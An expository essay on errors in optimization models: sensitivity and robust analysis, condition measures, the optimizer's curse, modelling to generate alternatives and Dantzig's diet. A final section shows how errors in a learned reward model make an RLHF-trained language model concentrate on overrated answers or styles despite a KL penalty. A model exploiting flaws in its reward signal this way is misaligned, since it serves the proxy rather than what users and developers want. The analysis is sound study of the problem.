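The standard report would not have revealed the problem. Its ranges for objective coefficients do not cover errors in the constraints. Its range for the right-hand side shows how far 23.4 can vary, and an analyst might be satisfied with a margin of 10% or even 100%. The analyst would need to know that a 0.1% error in the coefficients affects the fixed plan as much as raising the requirement from 23.4 to 128.3. The rates for constraint coefficients (shadow price times quantity) would hint at the problem if the constraint had a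 positive shadow price, but standard reports omit these rates.

The second half of the NETLIB study implies that re-solving would also fail to show the danger. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust plans, which satisfy every constraint for all data within a stated margin of error. With a margin of 0.1%, none of these plans was more than 1% worse than the original optimum. A robust plan remains feasible for any data within the margin, so the best plan for those data cannot be more than 1% worse either. An analyst who re-solved PILOT4 for a thousand slightly different data sets would therefore see an almost constant optimal value, even though the original plan failed for a large share of those data sets.

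### Why protection was cheap, and what it does not cover

A robust plan adds a reserve to each constraint. If a resource limit reads Σ a_j x_j ≤ b and each coefficient can be wrong by a fraction ε, the robust version is

Σ a_j x_j + ε Σ |a_j x_j| ≤ b.

When a constraint has large terms that cancel, the reserve is large compared with the right-hand side but small compared with the terms. In constraint 372, the left-hand side has to reach 128.3 with the nominal data instead of 23.4, and changing flows of about 105,000 by 0.1% is enough to achieve this. It is therefore less surprising that the reserve worsens the objective by less than 1%.

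In the workshop, the reserve reduces profit by about the same percentage as the error it covers. If each figure for hours per unit could be 10% too low, the robust plan under the correct profits would be to make 2.73 of A and 1.36 of B, which earns 19.1 instead of 21, or about 9% less.

Small errors in the data can still reduce profit after a user adjusts the plan to fit. In a toy example from *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the documentation for the commercial solver MOSEK, the optimal plan has a predicted profit of 8,820. When the data vary slightly and the user makes a straightforward adjustment, the expected profit is 7,843, or 11% less.

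Robust optimization would not have protected the workshop from the planted error. If all three profits can be wrong by the same percentage, the worst case lowers them all in proportion and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged, so the robust plan is again 2 of A and 4 of C. Ben-Tal and colleagues mention that engineers add 30 to 50% to the thickness of the bars in a railway bridge to cover what their models leave out. Cutting C's profit alone by 30% would lower it to 2.80 and keep the bad plan, while cutting it by 50% would rule that plan out. The method protects only against data inside the set the user specifies.

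Ben-Tal and colleagues argue for specifying such a set instead of probabilities. One might know how measurements scatter around the true value, but a planner needs the distribution of the true value given the recorded one. They doubt that this distribution makes sense for a single model whose data are fixed but unknown. The same doubt applies to the manager's probability p that C's record is wrong, used earlier to decide whether checking was worthwhile.

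They also write that sensitivity analysis "is aimed at a completely different question" from robust and stochastic optimization. In their description, it studies whether the nominal solution changes continuously with the data, while the other two look for a plan that can withstand errors. This is a fair description of shadow prices and ranging, but it is less fair to scenario testing, since the first half of the NETLIB study was itself a scenario test.

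### Plans that nobody can carry out exactly

Errors can also arise after the optimization, when people or machines carry out a plan imprecisely. If the workshop plans to make x units but makes 1% more, it uses the same number of hours as if each unit had taken 1% longer. The check for cancelling terms therefore covers implementation errors too.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski demonstrate the effect on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring, which amplifies or reverses its signal. The weights must keep the combined signal between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions while making its maximum strength in the unwanted directions as low as possible. A linear program finds weights that reduce this maximum to 0.018.

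With random errors of up to 0.1% in the computed weights, the strongest unwanted signal in 100 trials lies between 97 and 536. Such errors can change the total by at most 0.1% of the summed absolute contributions, so those contributions must add up to at least 500,000 in some direction. The optimizer found enormous weights whose contributions cancel almost perfectly, and nothing in the model penalized solutions that depend on that cancellation.

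A robust design that allows for errors of 0.1% in every weight at once has an unwanted signal of 0.110. A less cautious version, which treats the errors as random and ignores extremely unlikely combinations, achieves 0.065. Both levels barely change in trials with errors of 2%, twenty times the design margin. Protection more than triples the level of 0.018 calculated for the nominal design, although that level was never attainable with real components. The small loss from protection in the NETLIB problems therefore does not carry over to every model.

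### Condition measures

A single number for a whole model would be convenient. Ordóñez and Freund (2003), in *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Measures for Linear Optimization*, computed one for 89 NETLIB problems. The condition measure divides the size of the data by the size of the smallest change that would leave either the problem or its dual without a feasible solution:

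C(d) = ‖d‖ / min(ρ_P, ρ_D).

Here d stands for all the data, and ρ_P and ρ_D are the smallest changes that make the primal and the dual infeasible. If an arbitrarily small change is enough, the measure is infinite and the problem is called ill-posed.

Of the 89 problems, 63 (71%) were ill-posed. In nearly all of these, a tiny change to the data could make the primal infeasible. One cause was redundant equations. If a model contains both A + C = 6 and 2A + 2C = 12, changing the 12 to 12.001 leaves no solution. The other was inequalities that leave no room between them, such as a limit of 5 units and a requirement for at least 5. Solvers remove many such features before they start, and after CPLEX's routine preprocessing only 17 problems (19%) remained ill-posed.

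A high condition measure is poor evidence that a particular plan is fragile. None of the NETLIB problems had larger constraint violations than PILOT4. PILOT4 was ill-posed in its original form, but so were most of the other problems. After preprocessing, its measure was about 2 billion, and more than a dozen other problems had higher finite measures. The measure accounts for changes to any number except the bounds on the variables, including coefficients of 0 and 1 that are certainly exact. It also reflects whether any feasible plan would survive the changes, while a manager wants to know whether the chosen plan would.

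The result also depends on how the analyst writes the model. In a small example with two variables, Ordóñez and Freund got a measure of 171,200 when they wrote the bounds on the variables as ordinary constraints, and 445 when they replaced the variables by their distances from the bounds. Computing the measure requires solving 2n + 2m more linear programs for a model with n variables and m constraints, which took almost 67 hours for one of the largest problems.

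The workshop's condition measure can be calculated by hand. By Ordóñez and Freund's method, the data have size 30, the sum of the available hours. The smallest damaging change has size 4. It reduces C's 3 machine hours and 1 labour hour to zero, which would let the workshop make unlimited amounts of C. The condition measure is therefore 30/4 = 7.5, which is excellent, and it is the same whether the recorded value for C is 4 or 2.5.

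Ordóñez and Freund instead wanted to explain why interior-point solvers need more iterations for some problems than for others. Among the 72 problems where the measure was finite, its logarithm accounted for 42% of that variation, more than any measure of problem size they tried.

### Unbiased errors and optimistic forecasts

According to the optimizer's curse, unbiased errors produce optimistic forecasts, and we can measure this effect in the workshop. Suppose each recorded profit is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low, independently of the others. This gives eight equally likely sets of records. We find the best plan for each set and then evaluate it at the true profits. The averages are as follows.

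| | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Forecast for the chosen plan | 21.8 |
| Best plan with correct data | 21.0 |
| What the chosen plan earns | 20.5 |

On average, the workshop earns 1.3 less than forecast. Of this, 0.5 is lost by choosing the wrong plan in half the cases. No plan could have earned the other 0.8. The forecast includes it because the optimal value is a convex function of the profits, so its average over uncertain records is at least its value at the true profits. The forecast is too high in four of the eight cases, exact in two and too low in two, so a single season's accounts would be weak evidence of bias.

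Unbiased errors in the hours available, by contrast, lower the average forecast or leave it unchanged, because the optimal value is concave in the right-hand sides. They cause harm when the resulting plan needs more hours than the workshop has.

Errors in constraint coefficients can inflate the forecast and also make the plan infeasible. If A's recorded machine time is 10% too low, the forecast is 22.6, and if it is 10% too high, the forecast is 19.8. The average is 21.2, slightly above the true optimum of 21. The plan that gives the 22.6 forecast would need 26.1 machine hours, but only 24 are available.

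Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki, in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, study the same optimism when a company estimates its objective from data and then optimizes it. One of their corrections resembles cross-validation, in which an analyst chooses a plan with part of the data and evaluates it on the rest. This removes the optimism but underestimates the true value, probably because a plan chosen with less data is usually somewhat worse than the one chosen with all of it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) proposes a correction for a broader class of problems, where a decision has to minimize an average cost and only a sample of outcomes is available. The paper tests the correction on synthetic and real data.

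Ranging and shadow prices cannot detect this bias because they take the estimates as given. The workshop could detect it by estimating the profits of the products in the plan again, independently of the figures used to choose it. If the new estimates are unbiased, the revised forecast based on them is also unbiased for that plan.

### Portfolios of similar assets

*Error Maximization*, a chapter in a book for investors, explains the mechanism behind Michaud's warning about portfolios. The optimizer puts too much money into assets whose returns are overestimated or whose risks are underestimated. Adding more kinds of assets does not average out these errors and usually makes them worse. Even so, the chapter calls it a fallacy that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors.

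A small calculation shows how both claims can hold. Take two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An investor values a portfolio at its expected return minus 1.25 times its variance. If δ is the difference between the two expected returns on record, the best share of the asset with the higher figure is

w = 0.5 + δ / (5σ²(1 − ρ)),

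where σ is the standard deviation and ρ the correlation. With correct data the investor splits the money evenly. If the record puts one return at 9%, the investor puts everything into that asset. The same error would shift only 5% of the money if the assets were uncorrelated.

The portfolio changes completely but performs almost as well. Its true expected return is still 8%, and its standard deviation rises from 19.5% to 20%. By the investor's measure, the loss is equivalent to a quarter of a percentage point of return. The forecast is one percentage point too high, so, as in the workshop, the shortfall against the forecast is several times the loss from the wrong choice.

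Errors in risk can matter as much as errors in return when assets are close substitutes. If both returns are correct but one standard deviation is recorded as 19% instead of 20%, with the covariance unchanged, the investor puts 98% of the portfolio into that asset. Re-solving with slightly different data would immediately reveal that the portfolio is unstable, unless the investor compared only the optimal values.

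### Which diagnostic catches which error

In *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski (2012) sorts the usual sources of wrong data into prediction errors, measurement errors and implementation errors, and notes that practitioners traditionally ignore errors of 0.1% or less. Clerical mistakes, such as the planted one, are a fourth kind and can be any size. For each kind of error, the table lists the most useful check and one that would create false confidence.

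| Error in the numbers | Diagnostic that would flag it | Diagnostic that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a product in the plan is too high | Break-even value, compared with evidence from outside the model | Range expressed as a percentage of the record |
| Profit of an unused product is too low | Break-even value for bringing the product into the plan | Rates of change, which are zero for unused products |
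| A product in the plan needs more of a resource than recorded | Re-evaluating the fixed plan with higher requirements | Ranges for profits, and the shadow price if the resource looks plentiful |
| Tiny errors in large terms that nearly cancel | Sum of absolute terms divided by the right-hand side | Re-solving, ranges and condition measures |
| Imprecise execution of the plan | Re-evaluating the plan with slightly altered quantities | Re-solving, which assumes exact execution each time |
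| Many unbiased errors in the profits | Independent second estimate for the chosen plan | Shadow prices and ranging |
| Wrong returns or risks for similar assets | Comparing the portfolios chosen under slightly different data | Comparing only their optimal values |

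## Errors that no coefficient represents

The diagnostics described so far vary numbers that are already in the model. A model can also be wrong because it omits a constraint or an objective, or uses the wrong kind of formula for an effect. These structural errors have no entry in the data, so a sensitivity report cannot show them.

### A limit the model leaves out

Suppose that C does earn 4 and every other number on record is right, but the model omits an oven. Each unit of C needs an hour in the oven, which is free for only 2 hours. The solver still recommends 2 units of A and 4 of C for a profit of 26, but the workshop can make only 2 units of C.

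The sensitivity report contains no mistakes. In the model, the basis stays optimal while C's profit is between 2.75 and 5, and an extra labour hour adds 3 to the optimal value. If the analyst adds the oven to the model, the best plan becomes 2.5 of A, 0.75 of B and 2 of C, which earns 23.5, and the shadow prices change.

| | Price without the oven in the model | Price with the oven |
|---|---|---|
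| Machine hour | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Labour hour | 3 | 0.50 |
| Oven hour | not listed | 1.25 |

A manager who relied on the first column would pay up to 3 for an hour of overtime that brings in 0.50, and would not consider extending the oven's hours.

The model has no constraint for the oven, so there is no right-hand side for a shadow price, no optimality condition for ranging to use, and no data for a parametric path to vary. We could turn the omission into a wrong number by adding the row 0·C ≤ 2, in which the 0 should be a 1. The rate for that coefficient would still be zero, because the row does not restrict the plan and the oven's shadow price is therefore zero. A range would be more useful, since it would show that the plan works only if a unit of C needs half an hour or less in the oven, but an analyst would have to know about the oven already to add the row.

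Knowing which new constraint to check is harder than checking a plan against it. Once oven time is known to be limited, for example, the plan is easily shown to be infeasible, because four units of C need 4 oven hours and the workshop has 2.

Leaving out a constraint can only enlarge the feasible region, so it never lowers the calculated optimum. If the missing constraint would have ruled out the chosen plan, the omission is an exploited model error. A constraint included by accident is easier to find. If it costs the workshop money, it usually has a positive shadow price in the report, so a reader can ask whether it is real.

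### Missing goals and wrong formulas

Some omissions have the same effect as a wrong coefficient. If disposing of the waste from C costs 1.5 per unit, C earns 2.5 instead of 4, and we can still compare that figure with the break-even value of 2.75.

Other omissions have no equivalent among the coefficients. Suppose an important customer buys A only from workshops that also sell some B. The plan with A and C drops B altogether. Making 0.1 of B would reduce the calculated profit by only 0.33, which might be a small price for keeping the customer. But the customer's decision depends on whether there is any B at all, and no profit per unit can express that. (An automatic grader for an AI system has the same kind of gap if it does not check something its designers care about.)

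A wrong formula can even pass a check against the accounts. Ignoring the oven, suppose the workshop has to lower its price to sell more of C, so that the average profit per unit of C is 4 − 0.25q when it makes q units. The plan with 4 of C then earns 22, while the best plan, with 2.38 of A, 0.56 of B and 2.5 of C, earns 22.56. If the workshop makes 4 of C, the accounts will show an average profit of 3 per unit, which is inside the range of 2.75 to 5, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the plan was right. The fourth unit of C added only 2.25, which is below that range. The best plan is not at a corner, so no single profit figure for C would make it the only optimal plan of the linear program.

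### Dantzig's diets

George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method, once tried to follow a diet chosen by a linear program. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that his doctor put him on a diet in the early 1950s, when he worked at the RAND Corporation. He decided to let an IBM 701 computer choose his meals from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Since he expected to be hungry, he maximized fullness, which he measured by the weight of each food minus the weight of its water.

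Dantzig's first solution was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the model counted its whole weight as filling. A second number was probably wrong too, because 500 gallons fit under 1,500 calories only if a gallon has 3 calories or fewer, and real vinegar has several hundred. He removed vinegar from the list of foods.

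The next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. The numbers may well have been right, since 200 cubes within 1,500 calories means at most 7.5 calories per cube, which is believable. But the model had no limit on salt. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, and he credits this episode with the introduction of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

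The model's solution then included two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital, so he limited bran as well. The next menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran, which apparently had similar nutritional content. Anne then took some ideas from the menus and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

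Wrong data put the vinegar in the plan, while missing limits let in the bouillon, bran and molasses. Dantzig and his wife noticed all of them by reading the plan. Ranging would not have helped with the bouillon, because the plan was optimal for a model that had no limit on salt. The repairs were also too narrow. A maximum of three cubes does not limit salt from other foods, and limiting bran only moved the plan to the nearest substitute.

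Dantzig told the story some forty years later, so the quantities may not be exact. The errors in it were also unusually easy to see. Anyone can tell that 500 gallons of vinegar is absurd, but 4 units of C looks like a normal order unless you know about the oven.

### Searching for different plans of nearly equal value

Dantzig's article also describes an earlier diet problem, whose aim was to minimize cost. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest adequate diet for data published by the economist George Stigler. It cost $39.69 a year. Stigler had already used a shortcut to find a diet that cost $39.93, only 0.6% more. A difference of 24 cents a year is so small that anything the model leaves out, such as taste, could reasonably settle the choice between two such diets.

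Modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) applies this idea systematically. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, pointed out that when a model omits important elements, the best plan may lie in its "inferior region", among plans that others beat on every modelled goal. Changing the weights of those goals would never find it. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, added that many problems have solutions that are almost equal on the modelled issues but drastically different as plans, and that some of these may be much better on the omitted issues.

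The method starts by solving the model for its optimal value Z*. The analyst then chooses a permitted loss ε, such as 5%, and turns the old objective into a constraint. In the version called "hop, skip and jump", the new problem is to

minimize Σ x_j over the activities j used so far, subject to Σ c_j x_j ≥ (1 − ε)Z* and all the original constraints.

This step finds a plan that uses the activities in earlier plans as little as possible while staying within the permitted loss. The analyst then adds the new plan's activities to the list and repeats the step. If the model minimizes cost, the constraint instead caps cost at (1 + ε)Z*.

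In the workshop, the optimal plan uses A and C, so the next problem minimizes A + C. We can also find the smallest and largest amounts of each product that a plan within the permitted loss can contain.

| Permitted loss | A | B | C | Plan that minimizes A + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (value at least 24.7) | 0.70 to 2.43 | 0 to 0.39 | 2.96 to 5.30 | 2.26 of A, 0.39 of B, 2.96 of C |
| 10% (value at least 23.4) | 0 to 2.87 | 0 to 0.78 | 1.92 to 6 | 2.52 of A, 0.78 of B, 1.92 of C |

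A wide range means that the modelled profits hardly determine how much of the product to make, so the workshop can decide on other grounds at little cost. It also means that small errors in the data could change the recommended quantity considerably. A narrow range means that every plan within the permitted loss needs about the same amount, provided that the model is right. The workshop can't always choose a quantity from each range independently. At 10%, for example, it can make no A or 0.78 of B, but not both.

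If the oven is free for 2 hours, the alternative at 10% is feasible and earns only 0.1 less than the best plan within that limit. This is partly luck, because the result depends on how we measure the use of A and C. If we minimize the machine hours spent on them instead of the number of units, the alternative at 10% is 0.15 of B and 5.7 of C, which needs nearly three times the oven hours available.

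Pannell's runs with different crop shares, described earlier, explored near-optimal plans along one dimension. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, presented experimental evidence that people working with a model make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a set of similar ones, like those sensitivity analysis may produce.

### How energy planners use it

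MGA is now common in models that choose which power plants, storage and networks to build at the lowest total cost. The open-source modelling tool PyPSA has a built-in function for it. According to PyPSA's *Modelling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, a user can, for example, minimize renewable capacity under a cap on total cost to see how far storage or backup plants could replace it.

The cost of these systems is often very flat near the optimum. In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) compared six studies of European and American systems. With a 2% increase in total cost, wind capacity could differ from the optimal plan by as much as 47% of all renewable capacity, and solar capacity by as much as 68%. These are the largest changes in any of the studies, so the range may be narrower for a typical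 system. To test any claim that a technology is indispensable, Lombardi and colleagues recommend minimizing its use within a slightly larger budget, which takes little computation.

Hop, skip and jump finds one alternative at a time, so a handful of plans may leave out an important one. Newer methods therefore map the whole near-optimal set, at least for a few chosen quantities. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) does this for plans up to 10% more expensive than the optimum by constructing the smallest convex shape that encloses them.

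Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, combined MGA with scenarios for uncertain energy and CO₂ certificate prices at an industrial site in Germany that needs electricity, heating, cooling and steam. For each scenario, they computed the cheapest investment plan for a company that knew the prices in advance. They accepted only investments whose cost stayed within a fixed percentage of that minimum in every scenario. A plan made for a single scenario could cost up to 30.9% more than the minimum if another scenario occurred, while the best compromise never exceeded it by more than 2.2%.

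With a tolerance of 2.5%, every acceptable plan installed on-site renewables, heat storage and electric heating and cooling from 2030, but the sizes of individual components varied substantially. Raising the tolerance widened the capacity ranges most at first, and at 3.5% they were on average already about 60% as wide as at 10%.

The study also found that much of the width of the ranges came from surplus capacity, which is equipment that a plan adds without replacing anything and then hardly uses. This equipment may have some value as a reserve, but wide ranges can overstate the real choice, because part of the width is only the freedom to spend the permitted extra cost on idle equipment. Similarly, with a permitted loss of 5%, the workshop could make 2.43 of A and 3.13 of C and leave almost half a labour hour unused.

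### The cheapest path and the one Britain took

Energy studies usually permit a loss of between 2% and 20%, and Lombardi and colleagues call the historical support for these figures narrow. That support comes from *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016), which modelled the United Kingdom's electricity system from 1990 to 2014. Trutnevyte entered historical costs and demand as far as records allowed, computed the cheapest way to meet demand over the whole period, and used the same model to calculate the cost of what the country had actually built.

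The actual path cost 16% more than the cheapest one at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. To test whether input errors could explain the gap, Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times for each discount rate with randomly varied costs, demand and technology data. The gap over the full period ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one. None of the runs closed the gap, as some should have if errors of the assumed size explained it.

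Goals that the model omitted are part of the explanation. In the early 1990s, Britain rapidly built gas-fired power stations, partly because the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the dominant coal generators. The regulator let regional electricity companies pass the cost of buying from the newcomers on to customers, despite evidence that the new stations could be more expensive than those they replaced. The cheapest path had more coal and nuclear power. After 2005, climate policy brought in renewable plants that a model without such policies gave no reason to build.

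However, the gap includes more than the cost of these goals. The model chose with perfect foresight, so it anticipated the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which real investors could not do. Trutnevyte suggests repeating the exercise with the costs that people expected at the time. The comparison also does not show that the actual path was better than the cheapest one, since some of the extra cost may have been waste.

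For every run with randomly varied data, Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal paths, and found that together they enclosed the actual path in both cost and emissions. The agreement on total cost is weak evidence, because she set the permitted extra cost at 23% and 17%, the largest gaps from the random runs. The agreement on emissions is more independent, but the generated paths varied widely. Even in a single set of 500 paths without random variation in the data, the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. She concludes that one of the generated paths would match history only by luck, and recommends using them to find upper and lower bounds.

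### Who judges the alternatives

Every alternative comes from the same model as the original plan, so it can have the same fault. At a permitted loss of 5%, every plan for the workshop includes at least 2.96 units of C. The test for indispensable technologies would therefore classify about 3 units of C as necessary, although the oven has time for only 2.

The method also has trouble with the planted error, in which C earns 2.5 instead of the recorded 4. The correct plan, with A and B, has a calculated value of 21, compared with 26 for the flawed plan, so it would appear among the alternatives only if an analyst permitted a loss of about 19%. The alternative found at 10% contains less C and earns 20.5 at the true profits, compared with 20 for the flawed plan and 21 for the best one. But its calculated value is 2.6 lower than the flawed plan's, so a manager would need a reason from outside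 the model to prefer it.

That reason can come from separate data. *The optimal is not always the best (2025)*, for example, evaluated 260 near-optimal designs for a carbon-neutral energy system with life cycle assessment, which estimates environmental effects from the production of equipment to its disposal. The reason can also come from people who know the system, as it did in Dantzig's kitchen. His repeated runs were an accidental version of MGA, since each new limit made the model replace the food that had caused trouble. The successive optimal answers included bouillon, bran and molasses, and each had to be rejected by someone who would eat the diet.

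## From learned reward to trained policy

Dantzig could write down what he wanted from a diet, even if dry weight turned out to be a poor measure of fullness. The developers of a language model, a neural network that generates text, have no formula for a good answer, so they train a second network, the reward model, on people's judgments of answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. These scores can contain errors, as the workshop's record for C did.

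To collect the judgments, developers show people (or another AI system) two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the developers usually fit it so that the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. An answer that scores 1 more than its rival should win 73% of the comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

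The language model then goes through reinforcement learning. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each output. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the reward model gives a single score to the finished answer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often use an algorithm called PPO, largely because PPO offers a simple way to keep the policy close to the starting model.

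The method relies on the premise that if the learned reward is a good proxy for the true reward, raising the learned reward should also raise the true one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states this premise explicitly.

### Scores as profits, probabilities as quantities

Take a single prompt and suppose we could list every possible answer. Training would then choose the probabilities π(y) to

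maximize Σ π(y) r(y), subject to Σ π(y) = 1, with no negative probabilities.

This is a linear program with one constraint, and its parts correspond to those of the workshop.

| Workshop | Training |
|---|---|
| Profit per unit | Score r(y) |
| Quantity of a product | Probability π(y) |
| Hours available | One unit of probability to divide among the answers |
| Reduced cost of an unused product | Gap between the highest score and r(y) |
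| The accounts | New judgments of the answers |

The optimum is at a corner, where the answer with the highest score gets all the probability. If the best two answers score 5.00 and 4.99, an error of just over 0.01 can move all the probability from the first to the second.

The correspondence is imperfect because an analyst can correct the profit of C without changing the profit of A, but all of a reward model's scores depend on the same network parameters. Changing a parameter to lower one score also changes other answers' scores, so errors tend to affect groups of similar answers.

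There are also far too many possible answers to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Nobody can compute a reduced cost for each one, so developers have to work with samples.

A simplex solver stops when it has proved that its plan is optimal, whereas training usually stops after a set number of steps. Training also reinforces only the answers that the policy generates. If the algorithm draws eight answers per prompt, an answer with probability 0.001 has a 0.8% chance of being among them. A serious error in the score of a rare answer may therefore never affect the policy. The final policy also depends on the path that training takes, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that some errors in the reward can help.

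### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀ to π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and the coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

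*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, we get

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

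Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, so two answers with the same score keep their original probability ratio.

Substituting π* into the objective gives the optimal value, V = β log Z. Differentiating V and π* then gives the two rates we need for a sensitivity analysis:

- the optimal value changes with r(y) at the rate π*(y);
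- the probability π*(y) changes with r(y) at the rate π*(y)(1 − π*(y))/β.

The first rate matches the one for the workshop's profits. The second has no equivalent there, because the workshop's quantities stay constant until they jump. Under a KL penalty, the probabilities change whenever a score changes, and they change more when β is smaller.

### One overrated answer

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good and deserve a score of 0, but the reward model gives one of them a score of 1. This answer has a reference probability of 0.001. At β = 0.5, its trained probability is

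0.001 · e² / (0.999 + 0.001 · e²) = 0.007.

At β = 0.1, e² becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained policy gives the overrated answer with probability 0.957.

At zero error, the probability rises at a rate of 0.001 · 0.999/0.1, or about 0.01 per unit of error. By linear extrapolation, an error of 1 would raise the probability from 0.001 to only 0.011. The next table shows how the probability changes as the error grows, with β at 0.1.

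| Overrating | Trained probability | Rate at which the probability changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 1.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.644 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.42 |

The rate grows more than two hundredfold during training, so its starting value does not predict the outcome. It starts low because the answer is rare, and any equally rare answer would start just as low. Ranking the scores by their starting rates would put this one near the bottom, along with the workshop's unused products.

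After training, the optimal value changes with this score at a rate of 0.957. The rates for all answers are probabilities and add up to 1, so the optimal value is now far more sensitive to this score than to any other. An analyst would therefore know to show this answer to a person. That person would still have to judge it because, as in the workshop, a high rate does not prove that there is an error.

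The same rate also gives the trained policy's value once the error in the score is corrected. The penalized value at β = 0.1 is 0.314. If the score drops from 1 to 0 and the policy stays fixed, the value falls by 0.957, to −0.643. This is exact because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the scores. Re-solving with the correct score would give 0, the value of the reference policy, so the loss appears only when the fixed policy is re-evaluated, as in scenario testing.

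All the answers are equally good, so the loss here consists entirely of the penalty. The average score is 0.957 too high, but users get answers of the same quality as before, with much less variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalized problem has a unique optimum, which gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs. In our example every answer keeps some probability, but the other answers share only 4%, so the guarantee offers little protection at this β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected reward. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it, and the paper warns that developers must tune the penalty carefully.

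Errors of this type seem to be common. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are highly "oversensitive" even though they are good at telling better answers from worse ones. It groups scores into clusters so that small differences no longer count, which led to better policies in its experiments. Those experiments all used one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one training algorithm. Clustering would also do little about an error as large as the one in our example.

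### The price of a KL budget

Developers can cap the KL divergence at K instead of penalizing it, and maximize the average score under that cap. The Lagrangian is Σ π(y) r(y) + β(K − KL), so for the right β the solution is the same policy π*. By the same argument that gave the workshop's shadow prices, β is the shadow price of the cap, meaning that the best average score rises by β for each extra unit of K.

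In the example with β = 0.1, the trained policy has a KL divergence of 6.43. Raising the KL budget by 0.1 would allow an average score about 0.01 higher.

This interpretation fits a common practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The target is then the right-hand side of the constraint, and β is its Lagrange multiplier. With a target of 1 and correct scores, β would be zero in our example, since no answer is worth moving towards. The overrated answer raises β to 0.18 and its own probability to 0.22. An unexpectedly high β might therefore be a reason to check what the policy has started to produce, although a real improvement would also raise β.

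*Catastrophic Goodhart* also argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. For example, if the reward model overrates by 1,000 an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability, raising that probability to 0.001 raises the average score by 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. Developers can rule out this particular case by limiting scores to a fixed range, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* does with a range from −1 to 1.

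### When a whole style is overrated

Because a reward model's parameters are shared across answers, it is more realistic to assume that it overrates a style, such as answers with bulleted lists, than a single answer. If the scores of all the answers in a group rise by the same amount, the formulas above for a single answer's probability also apply to the group's total probability.

A common style can become dominant with a much smaller reward error than a rare answer needs. If 10% of the reference model's answers contain a list and the reward model overrates each of them by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the trained policy includes a list in 94% of its answers. The KL divergence is about 2, less than a third of what the rare answer required.

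*ARMOR* (2026) attributes this weakness to the KL divergence, which penalizes a policy for producing answers that are unlikely under the reference model but does little to penalize it for dropping answers the reference would have given. The policy can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" answers with little penalty if the reference model already produces them. But a coefficient as high as β = 1 penalized all deviations in the paper's experiments, including useful ones.

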